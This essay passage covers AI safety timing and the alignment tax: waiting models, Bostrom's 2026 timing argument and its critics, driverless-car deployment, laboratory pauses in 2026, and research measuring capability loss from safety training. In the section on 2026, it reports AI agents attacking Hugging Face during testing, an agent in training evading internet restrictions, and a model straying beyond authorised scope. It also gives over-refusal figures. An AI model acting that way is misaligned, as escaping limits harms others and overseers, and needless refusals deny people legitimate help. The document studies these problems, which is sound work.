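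A second policy lets developers advance until a model reaches a set threshold, and go further only with safeguards. OpenAI's High and Critical levels work roughly like this. A laboratory might release a model that can find serious weaknesses in software, but only with filters that block its use in attacks, and give the unfiltered version to a few vetted customers. Harmless progress continues in the meantime. The policy fails if the tests miss a dangerous ability, or if the developer moves the threshold when it becomes inconvenient.

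Another approach is to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom has argued since 2002 for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Technology Development*, turned this into a principle for governments and funders. They count a technology as protective if it makes a dangerous one safer, defends people against it or replaces it with something less risky. Suppose a tool that can disguise a toxin's genetic sequence arrives in 2027, and screening software that recognises the disguise arrives in 2029. Finishing the software two years earlier would close the gap as well as delaying the tool would, without a ban. The principle is harder to apply to a technology that is both dangerous and protective, such as a model that finds weaknesses in programs.

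The last policy is to develop safety and capability at the same time. Most software companies work this way and rely on early users to find faults. This approach suits products whose failures are small and easy to correct.

A laboratory can combine these policies. It might train models freely, require safeguards before staff use models above a threshold, and spend its spare money on DNA screening. "Safety first" therefore means little unless someone specifies which step must wait and what evidence would allow it to proceed.

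### When safety work is worth most

One can argue for starting safety research early without arguing that other work should stop. Ord asked in 2014 when labour aimed at existential risk does the most good, given that such work would probably take decades, and found reasons both to start early and to wait. People see distant dangers less clearly, so they can target research on a specific problem better once the problem is close. But a field's course is easier to change before the field has built up momentum, and time spent on training or recruitment brings benefits in every later year. Some research also has what he calls serial depth, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before, so adding many researchers near the end can't make up for a late start.

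How much these effects matter depends on the deadline. After a decade, a researcher who spent the first two years training two others and then worked alongside them will have contributed to 24 years of research instead of ten. If the dangerous system arrives after two years, the same choice will have produced no research. Ord recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade. That decade has passed, so his reasoning now gives more weight to direct work on particular dangers.

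Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, reached a firmer conclusion, which is that people should prefer earlier work, other things being equal. Nobody knows when a given risk will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on these risks later. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a dangerous AI system arrives in three years, by which time researchers will have done 30 person-years of work on it. Otherwise it arrives in 15 years, after 6,000 person-years. If every doubling of the work removes the same amount of risk, the value of one more person-year is proportional to:

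- Now: 0.2/30 + 0.8/6,000
- In ten years' time: 0.8/6,000

The work done now is worth about 51 times as much, mainly because of the small chance that the system comes soon. In a post about the article, *Report allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt suggested that people might be investing too little in that scenario, since there would be no time to address it later.

The ratio in this example applies to a very small field. About 1,100 people now work on AI safety, so three more years would add at least 3,300 person-years of work. If the later total were 30,000, work done now would be worth only about three times as much as work done in ten years. The argument still supports early work, but much less strongly than it did in 2015.

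*Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the right work can depend on whether a danger comes early or late, and recommends a portfolio that covers both cases. It also gives limited foresight as a reason to focus on near-term risks, because people can target their efforts against those risks better.

The main argument against early safety research is that the systems that matter don't exist yet. Researchers can study today's models and develop theories, but they don't know how a much more capable system will work, so their methods may not apply to it. Someone who spent 2020 studying how a single language model answers questions would have learned little about what 700 agents do when they share a message board. An argument against holding back capability is that rivals may not wait. If one laboratory pauses alone, a less careful company may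 build the system first, and the laboratory's safety research will then protect nobody unless that company adopts it.

### A simple waiting model

A short calculation shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose humanity will launch a powerful system once, and a failed launch would be fatal and final. Let *p* be the probability that a launch today would fail, and let safety research reduce that risk at a continuous rate *s*. Waiting has its own danger, since whoever is supposed to benefit may not survive the wait. Let *m* be the yearly rate of that background hazard. The chance of surviving until year *t* and then having a successful launch is:

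*V*(*t*) = e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*e^(−*st*))

The first factor falls as the wait grows longer and the second rises. Differentiating *V* and setting the result to zero gives the risk that remains at the best moment to launch:

*p*e^(−*st*) = *m* / (*m* + *s*)

If the risk today is already below *m*/(*m* + *s*), the best choice is to launch at once. Otherwise the best wait is:

*t* = ln(*p*(*m* + *s*) / *m*) / *s*

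With a 20% risk today and *s* = 30% a year, the answer depends heavily on *m*. A person expected to live another 40 years has a background hazard of about 1/40, or 2.5% a year. The best remaining risk is then 7.7%, which takes 3.2 years to reach. For humanity as a whole, the background hazard is the risk of extinction from other causes. If that is 0.1% a year, the best remaining risk is 0.33% and the wait is 13.7 years. Ord's estimates for everything except AI imply a similar hazard, slightly under 0.08% a year.

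The table gives the chance of success for three launch dates.

| Launch date | An average person lives to see it succeed (*m* = 1/40) | Humanity survives and it succeeds (*m* = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 80% | 80% |
| After 3.2 years | 85% | 92% |
| After 13.7 years | 71% | 98% |

Both columns describe the same technology and safety research, and differ only in whose survival counts. Someone who thinks only of people alive today would rather launch immediately than wait 13.7 years, because so many of those people would die during the wait. For a much safer launch, someone concerned with the survival of the species would accept those deaths, which would happen anyway without the new system.

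People alive today would also disagree about when to launch. Someone expected to live ten more years has about a 10% chance of dying each year. That person should want to launch at once, because the current risk of 20% is below 25%, the level at which launching becomes their best choice. Someone expected to live 60 more years should prefer to wait four and a half years.

For the average person, the best wait before launch is longest, at about 3.2 years, when safety research progresses at an intermediate rate. If research reduces the risk by only 10% a year, launching immediately is best, because waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. If it reduces the risk by 90% a year, the best wait is 2.2 years, because the work is soon done. For humanity as a whole, slow progress instead lengthens the best wait, to about 30 years at 10% a year.

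The model can treat a reckless rival as additional background hazard. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a rival launches first, and that its launch would certainly fail. Humanity's background hazard then rises from 0.1% to 10.1% a year, and the remaining risk at which it is best to launch rises to 25%. Even someone who cares only about the species should therefore launch today at a risk of 20%. This result depends on the assumption that the rival is so much worse. Two laboratories may each believe this of the other, and each would then rush because it expects the other to.

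The model leaves out a great deal. It assumes a single launch that either succeeds or destroys everything, but developers release today's general systems repeatedly, and failures have so far been partial. It also assumes that safety research keeps reducing the risk at the same rate forever, and nobody has measured that rate. Still, two people who disagree about waiting can use the model to ask each other what they believe about *p* and *s* and whose survival they have in mind.

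### Moving quickly, then pausing

Bostrom became known partly for arguing that extinction would be incomparably worse than other disasters. In 2003 he wrote that, from a utilitarian point of view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In his 2026 paper, he considers what would be best for people who already exist and reaches a very different conclusion about timing. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligent system could prevent most deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

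He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If people kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Launching raises average life expectancy if the probability *x* that it kills everyone satisfies:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. In the general form of the rule, *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q₀* and *q₁* are the quality of life before and after:

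*x* < 1 − (*q₀m₁*) / (*q₁m₀*)

The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life by only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Bostrom said in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not necessarily endorse a standpoint that counts only existing people, though he thinks it could form part of a more plausible view.

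In his second model, the launch can be delayed while safety improves. This model resembles the simple one above, but it also counts the years people live before the launch. The table shows how long to wait, by his calculations, as he adds further assumptions. Each column gives the risk of launching today and how much of the remaining risk safety research removes each year.

| Assumptions | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year |
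|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | No wait | 9.4 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 29 years | 11.3 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years |
| Also, each extra year of life is worth less than the last | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |
| Risk at launch, with all these assumptions | 18% | 48% | 21% |

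(One entry in the published results for the simplest version looks like a misprint. For a 95% risk falling by 1% a year it gives a wait of 14.3 years, while Bostrom's own formula gives about 31.)

Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest. This is true of most of his results, but in the middle column the best delay goes from zero to 29 years and back to zero as two assumptions about people's preferences change. In the last row, which includes every assumption, some of his best launch dates still leave nearly an even chance that everyone dies.

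However good life becomes after launch, an immediate launch is not always justified, because a person has to survive both the wait and the launch to enjoy it. Without discounting, launching immediately can be best only if the risk is at most *m₀*/(*m₀* + *r*), where *r* is the continuous rate of safety progress. This is the same limit as in the simple model.

Bostrom separates the time before anyone can build the system from a deliberate pause afterwards, when it exists but its developers have not yet deployed it widely. He expects safety research to speed up at the start of the pause, because researchers can then examine the real system and use it in their work. In his example, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, at 25% for the next year, at 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and at 2% from then on.

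These rates explain why many of the pauses he finds best last about 1.3 years. The first 0.3 years remove about 30% of the risk, and the next year brings the total reduction to 48%. At the slower of the two rates, the following five years remove only 23% of the remaining risk. If the system is available now and the risk of launching it is 50%, he finds that the best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 26%.

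Bostrom also considers a developer who can speed up the first phase. In one scenario, the system would normally take 20 years to build, and safety research removes 5% of the risk each year until it is built. With a starting risk of 20%, the best plan is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch almost 19 years early. The risk of extinction at launch would be about 10%, compared with about 5% if the developer kept to the normal schedule and then paused for the best length of time. Moving quickly roughly doubles the risk, but it gives people who would otherwise die in those 19 years a chance to live.

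He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy depends on his assumption that the pause would begin with a burst of progress. If the risk fell no faster after the system existed than before, pausing at that point would achieve much less.

### Testing during a pause

In the last of his models, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, but they can test it. The risk at the start of the pause is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Developers run another test whenever safety work has removed a further 20% of the risk. The tests are crude, since a system with a 20% risk fails a test only 20% of the time.

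Even a crude test can change the estimated risk considerably. Before any test, the average risk is 50%. Ignoring the safety work done in the meantime, one pass lowers the average to about 20% and a second lowers it to 12%. Failing the first test instead raises it to 80%. The changes are this large because the developer starts with so little idea of the risk, and a developer who was already fairly sure would learn less.

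When tests are available, the best plan is to let their results determine when to launch instead of fixing a date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because developers no longer hold back systems that repeatedly pass. Testing improves the result, as Bostrom measures it, in all eight of his scenarios, but never by more than 4%.

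He adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. OpenAI had warnings for weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but continued the tests. The attack also exposes a gap in the model, which treats a finished system as safe to study and dangerous to launch. The agents did their damage during internal testing. If testing can itself cause a catastrophe, developers need strong containment before the pause begins, and some of the safety work has to come before the capability.

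Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raises a different problem with pausing late. In issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he writes that critics might compare it to catching a falling knife, where grabbing too early hurts and grabbing too late lets the knife do its damage. Developers would have to recognise the right moment while the system was improving quickly and competitors were close behind.

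Bostrom is also wary of how people would carry out a pause. A pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause again. One that exempts national security could move the work into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms continue to improve while training stops, progress afterwards could be sudden and harder to control. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He finds a pause relatively attractive when a developer with a clear lead uses some of that lead to take precautions, since the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead amounts to a few months.

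### Objections to Bostrom's argument

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom as a major influence, objects most strongly to Bostrom restricting his analysis to people alive today. He accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way out, because Bostrom can answer anyone who calls the conclusion reckless by saying that he was only working out what one standpoint implies. Bostrom does state the restriction clearly in his title and text, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. However, he presents the comparison with surgery as the right way to think about superintelligence in general, and a reader could easily remember it without the restriction.

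The go/no-go rule also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people. This follows from a footnote in which Bostrom says that *x* can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. If 97% of people died, 240 million would survive and could have descendants, so anyone who gives even slight weight to future generations has a reason to think the 97% chance of extinction is worse.

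Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom considers how much people care about their relatives, but thinks the effects roughly cancel out, since grandparents want their grandchildren to be safe and grandchildren want their grandparents to live. This leaves out people who care about humanity's future, or who don't want anyone to gamble with their lives. In the online discussion, Bostrom agreed that people have preferences his calculation does not capture.

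The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A heart patient agrees to an operation that risks only her own life, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would risk everyone's. Haggstrom thinks unanimous agreement would be too much to ask, because one person could then block the launch forever, but he would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. No institution can currently collect that consent. The objection about consent doesn't depend on *p* or *s*, so better estimates of them would not answer it.

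Another critic in the same discussion applied the argument to earlier generations, who also faced certain death. If any of them had believed in a dangerous route to immortality, the same reasoning would have justified gambling on it, and humanity might not have survived. Bostrom could answer that superintelligence offers a much more realistic hope than anything they had. His conclusion would then depend as much on a forecast about medicine as on one about AI.

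He acknowledges that progress in medicine by other routes would weaken the case for speed. If it became clear that the death rate from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would expose people to about as much risk of death as a delay of less than ten years does now. Domain-specific systems for biology might help bring about that fall and so make it easier to wait for safer general-purpose systems.

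His figures also overstate how many people would die during a short delay. A constant death rate of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that 2.5% of people die each year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion people. The rate is this low because most people alive are young or middle-aged. If *m* is 0.8% in the simple model, the best wait roughly doubles, from 3.2 years to 6.8, and the risk remaining after it falls from 7.7% to 2.6%. So even if only existing people count, the case for waiting is stronger than he suggests.

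*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a conclusion similar to Bostrom's for different reasons. It disputes the idea that AI's link to extinction puts it in a separate class from housing, medicine or war, and that AI therefore needs different methods of analysis. This objection is reasonable for most uses of AI but less convincing for a decision that could end in extinction, because ordinary policy analysis relies on being able to correct mistakes.

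### The cost of delaying safer cars

Driverless cars do allow mistakes to be corrected, which weakens the case for delaying them. Kalra and Groves (2017), in RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They simulated US road deaths under many assumptions about how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve. Over the long run, the early policy saved more lives in every case they examined, often by more than half a million. In the short run, it saved more lives in nearly all cases.

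About 36,500 people die on American roads each year. Suppose driverless cars could replace a tenth of driving, which accounts for 3,650 of those deaths. If they were 10% safer, they would save 365 lives a year. If cars that are 75% safer will be ready in eight years whatever the regulator decides, allowing the first cars now saves 2,920 lives over those eight years and loses nothing afterwards.

The result could change if early crashes turned the public against the technology. Suppose a backlash delayed the better cars by two years. Those cars would have saved about 2,740 lives a year, so the delay would lead to about 5,480 more deaths. Early release would then do more harm than good if the chance of a backlash were above 53%. The setbacks at Uber and Cruise show that this is a realistic concern. But each affected a single company, and Waymo continued to expand, which suggests that the chance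 of a delay to the whole industry is below 53%.

Cars that are 10% safer on average could also have a serious defect on one kind of road, or shift risk to pedestrians. A regulator can address this by approving cars for some conditions before others. Waymo's injury record suggests that keeping driverless cars off city streets until they are nearly perfect would lead to more deaths, although Waymo's own death rate is still unknown. Its cars' repeated failures in construction zones are a good reason to keep them off freeways until the company has fixed the problem.

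Driverless cars can be deployed gradually, unlike the system in the waiting model, which has a single launch. A company can put a hundred cars on the road, watch them and withdraw them if needed, and the harm they can do grows with the size of the fleet. Driving also produces much of the evidence that makes later versions safer, so a long wait before deployment may slow safety progress instead of letting it catch up.

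Current general-purpose models fall between the two cases. Developers have been able to stop and correct the models' failures so far, which favours releasing them in stages and learning from use. But the harm an agent can do is not limited by the size of a fleet, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. Developers should therefore have to meet a stricter condition before taking steps they cannot reverse, such as publishing weights or giving agents wide access to the internet.

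### What laboratories did in 2026

Anthropic was the best-known supporter of setting conditions in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

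The new rule resembles the kind of pause that Bostrom finds relatively attractive, in which a leader uses part of its lead to work on safety. But if leads last only a few months and nobody is sure who is ahead, the condition for such a pause will rarely be met. It is least likely to be met in a close race, when every company is under the most pressure to cut corners on safety.

OpenAI paused some of its work more than once. In early August, after the Hugging Face attack, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Reuters, it stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back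 its largest planned training run until 28 August.

OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, in a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Only a small group of testers was to have access to its full abilities. The company was applying the threshold policy by releasing a model it judged dangerous, but with safeguards.

In the waiting model, a two-week pause removes about 1% of the risk if research reduces risk at a continuous rate of 30% a year, and between 4% and 5% at the 70% a year that Bostrom assumes for the start of a pause. A pause this short is therefore worthwhile mainly when developers have a particular fault to repair, as OpenAI did after the attack.

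The next pause was broader and followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round OpenAI's internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards.

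On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. This is the year's clearest example of a company basing a release decision on a safety test, which Bostrom says companies must do for testing to be worth anything.

These decisions show that a leading company can stop, at least briefly, without a law requiring it, but not that it would stop for long, or at all if it hadn't just had an embarrassing incident. "Confident" is also a weak condition, because outsiders can't check it and the company making the decision loses money while it waits.

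A safety case written before training could make the condition more definite. In it, a company might claim that agents can reach the internet only through one monitored route, that staff will see any attempt to get round it within an hour, and that a named person will then stop the run. The incident of 20 September would have disproved the first claim. OpenAI would have had to repair the fault and show with new tests that the claim was true again before it resumed the run. An outside evaluator could then check whether the company had met its own terms, though meeting them wouldn't prove that the model was safe in general.

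Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for going further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Admitting evaluators does little to reduce a company's lead, but slowing down could reduce it a great deal unless competitors slow down too. Neither company promised to slow down alone.

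Haggstrom had criticised Amodei earlier in the year for insisting that laboratories keep advancing, so the September essay was a notable change of emphasis. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

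## Whether making systems safer makes them less capable

A laboratory that pauses loses time, and making a model safer may also make it worse at its work. Researchers call such losses the alignment tax, or the safety tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on an online forum, defines the tax as what developers give up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, but if alignment makes a system useless, people have to choose between unsafe AI and no AI. The actual tax is probably somewhere in between.

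### Four costs with one name

People use the term for at least four different costs:

- Lower performance: after safety training, a model may solve fewer maths problems or write worse programs.
- Refusals of legitimate requests: a model may refuse to tell a nurse which dose of a drug is dangerous.
- Delay: testing and repairs postpone a release, as OpenAI's pauses did in 2026.
- Money and computing power: developers have to pay for staff, data, extra training and monitoring.

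A developer can avoid one of these drawbacks and still face another. A filter that blocks every question about viruses takes little work to write and leaves the model's maths score unchanged, but it makes the model useless to a virologist. A driverless car that stops whenever it is unsure may avoid collisions but block a street. Refusals can even make people less safe, as when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the July intrusion.

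Papers also differ in how they define the "tax", or loss of performance, from safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts a model's benchmark score after safety training from its score before, so the tax is negative if the model improves. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use nearly the same subtraction but replace any negative result with zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a sacrifice that safety training "inevitably" causes, which assumes that safety training always makes models less capable. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the term for the way that training a model on one value shifts its other values.

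### The first measurements

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, made the alignment tax widely known. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues took GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, and trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People ranked the model's answers, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and GPT-3 learned to give answers that the second model scored highly. Human judges preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

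InstructGPT was much more useful to most people than GPT-3, but it did worse on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss, but not all of it, by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studied the loss more systematically in OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with three billion weights. They repeatedly generated several answers to each prompt and trained the model on the one that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse. Common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined, so whether a developer saw a gain or a loss on that test would have depended on when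 they stopped training.

Most remedies Lin and colleagues tried reduced the forgetting but also the reward. The best compromise was to average the model's weights from before and after the training. With equal proportions, a weight that was 0.4 before and 0.6 after becomes 0.5. They then used different proportions in different layers. When they applied this method to Zephyr-7B, a larger model that had already had its alignment training, its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3% and its reading and translation improved slightly. They acknowledge, however, that the method does not eliminate the tax.

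### A large loss in reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Its main model, s1.1-32B, had learned from examples how to reason but had received no safety training afterwards. It gave harmful answers to 60.4% of 1,000 harmful test questions, up from 16.7% for the ordinary model it came from.

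Huang and colleagues trained the reasoning model on 1,000 safety examples, going through them five times, and compared two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, every harmful question is followed by the same kind of short, fixed reasoning and a refusal. SafeChain's examples have long reasoning before the answer. DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but the average score on three maths and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The ordinary model scored 40.8%, so the safety training removed everything the model had gained on these tests from learning to reason. SafeChain lowered the average score by only 7.1 points but left harmful answers at 30.8%.

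Training with DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight specialised chips, and training with SafeChain took fifteen. The safety training used very little computing power, but it halved the model's score.

A model trained on the same short reasoning a thousand times may learn to reason less, in which case poor training data caused this loss. Results from two more models support that explanation. SafeChain's examples came from a DeepSeek model, and when Huang and colleagues trained another DeepSeek model on them, its science score fell by only one point. Training a model called LIMO on SafeChain lowered its science score by eight points, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

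*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the explanation by rewriting safety examples to resemble the target model's own output. With the DirectRefusal data, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% over ordinary training while keeping the safety gains. The further the examples were from the model's own style, the more reasoning ability the model lost. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses a similar approach, steering a model towards refusing and having it write its own safety examples. It reports a good balance between safety and reasoning.

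### Smaller costs with better methods

The training method matters as well as the data. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) used the same safety prompts to compare supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. On a DeepSeek model with seven billion weights, reinforcement learning raised the share of harmful requests the model refused from 26% to 66%, and scores on all four reasoning tests rose slightly. On Qwen3-8B, three of the four scores rose or stayed level and the other fell by 1.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning did worse overall. With one set of example answers, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a maths competition from 74% to 60% and barely improved the model's safety.

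Jia and colleagues tested no model with more than eight billion parameters and made no determined attempts to get round the safeguards. Their safety benchmarks give higher scores for refusing, and the researchers did not check whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests.

Other researchers prevent the loss by restricting what safety training can change. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, first record the inputs *K* that reach each layer of a model when it works on 1,000 ordinary problems. A layer with weights *W* turns those inputs into *WK*. They then allow only changes Δ for which Δ*K* = 0, which means that:

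(*W* + Δ)*K* = *WK*

The layer's output can therefore change for harmful requests while staying exactly the same for the ordinary problems. In practice the protection is approximate, because few changes meet the condition exactly and 1,000 problems cannot represent everything a model does.

Most general scores changed by no more than a point on two models, which had seven and eight billion weights. Niu and colleagues report a worst loss of 2.67%, but their own results include a fall of 2.92 points on an instruction-following test. Older methods lowered scores much more. One of them, SafeRLHF, cut a Qwen model's maths score from 75% to 45% and also made the model easier to attack.

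At each step of training, Sun and colleagues calculate the change that would improve safety and the change that would improve reasoning. They alter the safety change only when the two conflict, by removing the part that works against reasoning. For example, if a step east would improve reasoning, and one step west and two steps north would improve safety, the method drops the step west and keeps the two steps north. This protects reasoning only when the changes are very small, so some loss can still build up over a long training run.

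The table compares these results. The general scores for Jia and Niu are simple averages of the benchmark scores they report. The studies used different tests, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Study | Model | General score, before and after | Safety result, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, DirectRefusal | s1.1-32B | 63.4 → 32.5 | Harmful answers 60.4% → 0.8% |
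| Huang and colleagues, SafeChain | s1.1-32B | 63.4 → 56.3 | Harmful answers 60.4% → 30.8% |
| Jia and colleagues, reinforcement learning | DeepSeek 7B | 54.5 → 55.9 | Refusals of harmful requests 26% → 66% |
| Jia and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Qwen3-8B | 67.7 → 68.5 | Refusals of harmful requests 40% → 58% |
| Niu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9 → 59.1 | Successful attacks 13.8% → 0.5% |
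| Niu and colleagues | Llama3-8B | 43.6 → 43.0 | Successful attacks 7.5% → 0.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B | 65.5 → 64.8 | Average safety score 44.0 → 92.8 |

An average can hide a loss that matters to some users. The DeepSeek model in the last row lost only 0.7 points on average, but its score on one programming test fell from 39.8 to 33.7. Small gains and small losses are both unreliable, because one of the maths tests in several of these studies has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by more than three points.

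The size of the models tested is a further limitation. Sun and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1, by far the largest model in these studies at 671 billion weights, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 86.6 to 85.3. But DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025 and is much weaker than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The results are good evidence that a developer can make a small model refuse harmful requests with little loss in benchmark scores, but much weaker evidence about keeping a powerful agent within its limits.

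Developers can also intervene earlier, by building alignment into a model's initial training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests this approach and finds that average scores on seven benchmarks fall by two to four points. It describes this loss as minimal, which is probably true for most users.

Recent figures for the extra computing power that safety methods need are also low. The method in *Emergent Alignment* (2026) makes fine-tuning about 3% longer. Niu and colleagues' method makes each training step 5% to 8% longer than training without protection, but about a fifth shorter than the standard protection it replaces. None of these figures includes salaries, testing or monitoring after release. If a developer used a second model to check everything an agent did, and that model cost a tenth as much to run as the agent, running costs would be 10% higher for as long as the agent was in use.

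### Refusals of legitimate requests

Measuring only a model's reasoning can miss other ways that safety training makes it less useful. Sun and colleagues also tested whether their models wrongly refused harmless requests that look suspicious, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The original DeepSeek 7B model refused 4.67% of them. After safety training, it refused 47.67%, although its reasoning score had hardly changed.

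They then added training on harmless requests, rewarding the model for recognising them as harmless and answering helpfully. Wrongful refusals fell to 22.33%, still almost five times the original rate, and the average on two safety tests fell from 99.0 to 96.1. Judging by the two scores that Sun and colleagues report for both versions, their headline safety results for this model appear to come from the version without the extra training. Those results and the lower refusal rate therefore probably describe different versions of the model.

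These tests use deliberately misleading requests, so models fail them more often than they wrongly refuse requests in ordinary use. Suppose a service handles a million legitimate requests a day and 1% of them resemble the test. The original model would wrongly refuse about 470 of those requests a day, the safety-trained model about 4,770, and the corrected model about 2,230. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the refusals prevent. A few thousand wrongful refusals would be easy to justify if they stopped a bioweapon, but not if they only stopped some rude jokes.

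### Young's geometric account

Most of this research measures the tax after training. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a way to predict it beforehand. A model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer and moving it in others makes the model better at particular tasks. The task directions and all their combinations form the capability subspace.

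The tax rate measures how far the safety direction overlaps with that subspace. If *v* is a safety direction of length 1 and *P* projects it onto the capability subspace, the rate is:

τ = ‖*Pv*‖²

The projection is like the shadow a stick casts on the floor when the sun is directly overhead. The stick is the safety direction, the floor is the capability subspace, and the tax rate is the square of the shadow's length, taking the stick's length as 1. If the stick stands at 90 degrees to the floor, it has no shadow and the rate is 0. At 60 degrees, the shadow's length is cos 60° = 0.5 and the rate is 0.5² = 0.25.

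A rate of 0.25 does not mean that the model loses a quarter of its ability. Suppose training can move the point by at most a distance *B*. The greatest gain in safety that leaves capability unchanged is then:

*B*√(1 − τ)

This equals *B* at 90 degrees and 0.87*B* at 60 degrees. At 60 degrees, a developer who insists on losing no capability would therefore give up 13% of the possible safety gain. Niu's method involves roughly this trade-off, because it limits safety training to changes that don't affect ordinary work.

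Squaring removes the sign, so the rate cannot show whether safety training would help or harm a capability. For a single capability, a full step in the safety direction raises capability by half a step if the safety and capability directions are 60 degrees apart, and lowers it by half a step if they are 120 degrees apart. The rate is 0.25 in both cases. Young allows for a "negative tax", in which better capability also improves safety, but describes a rate near 1 as meaning that every safety gain lowers capability by nearly as much. By the paper's formulas, that is true only when the directions are opposed.

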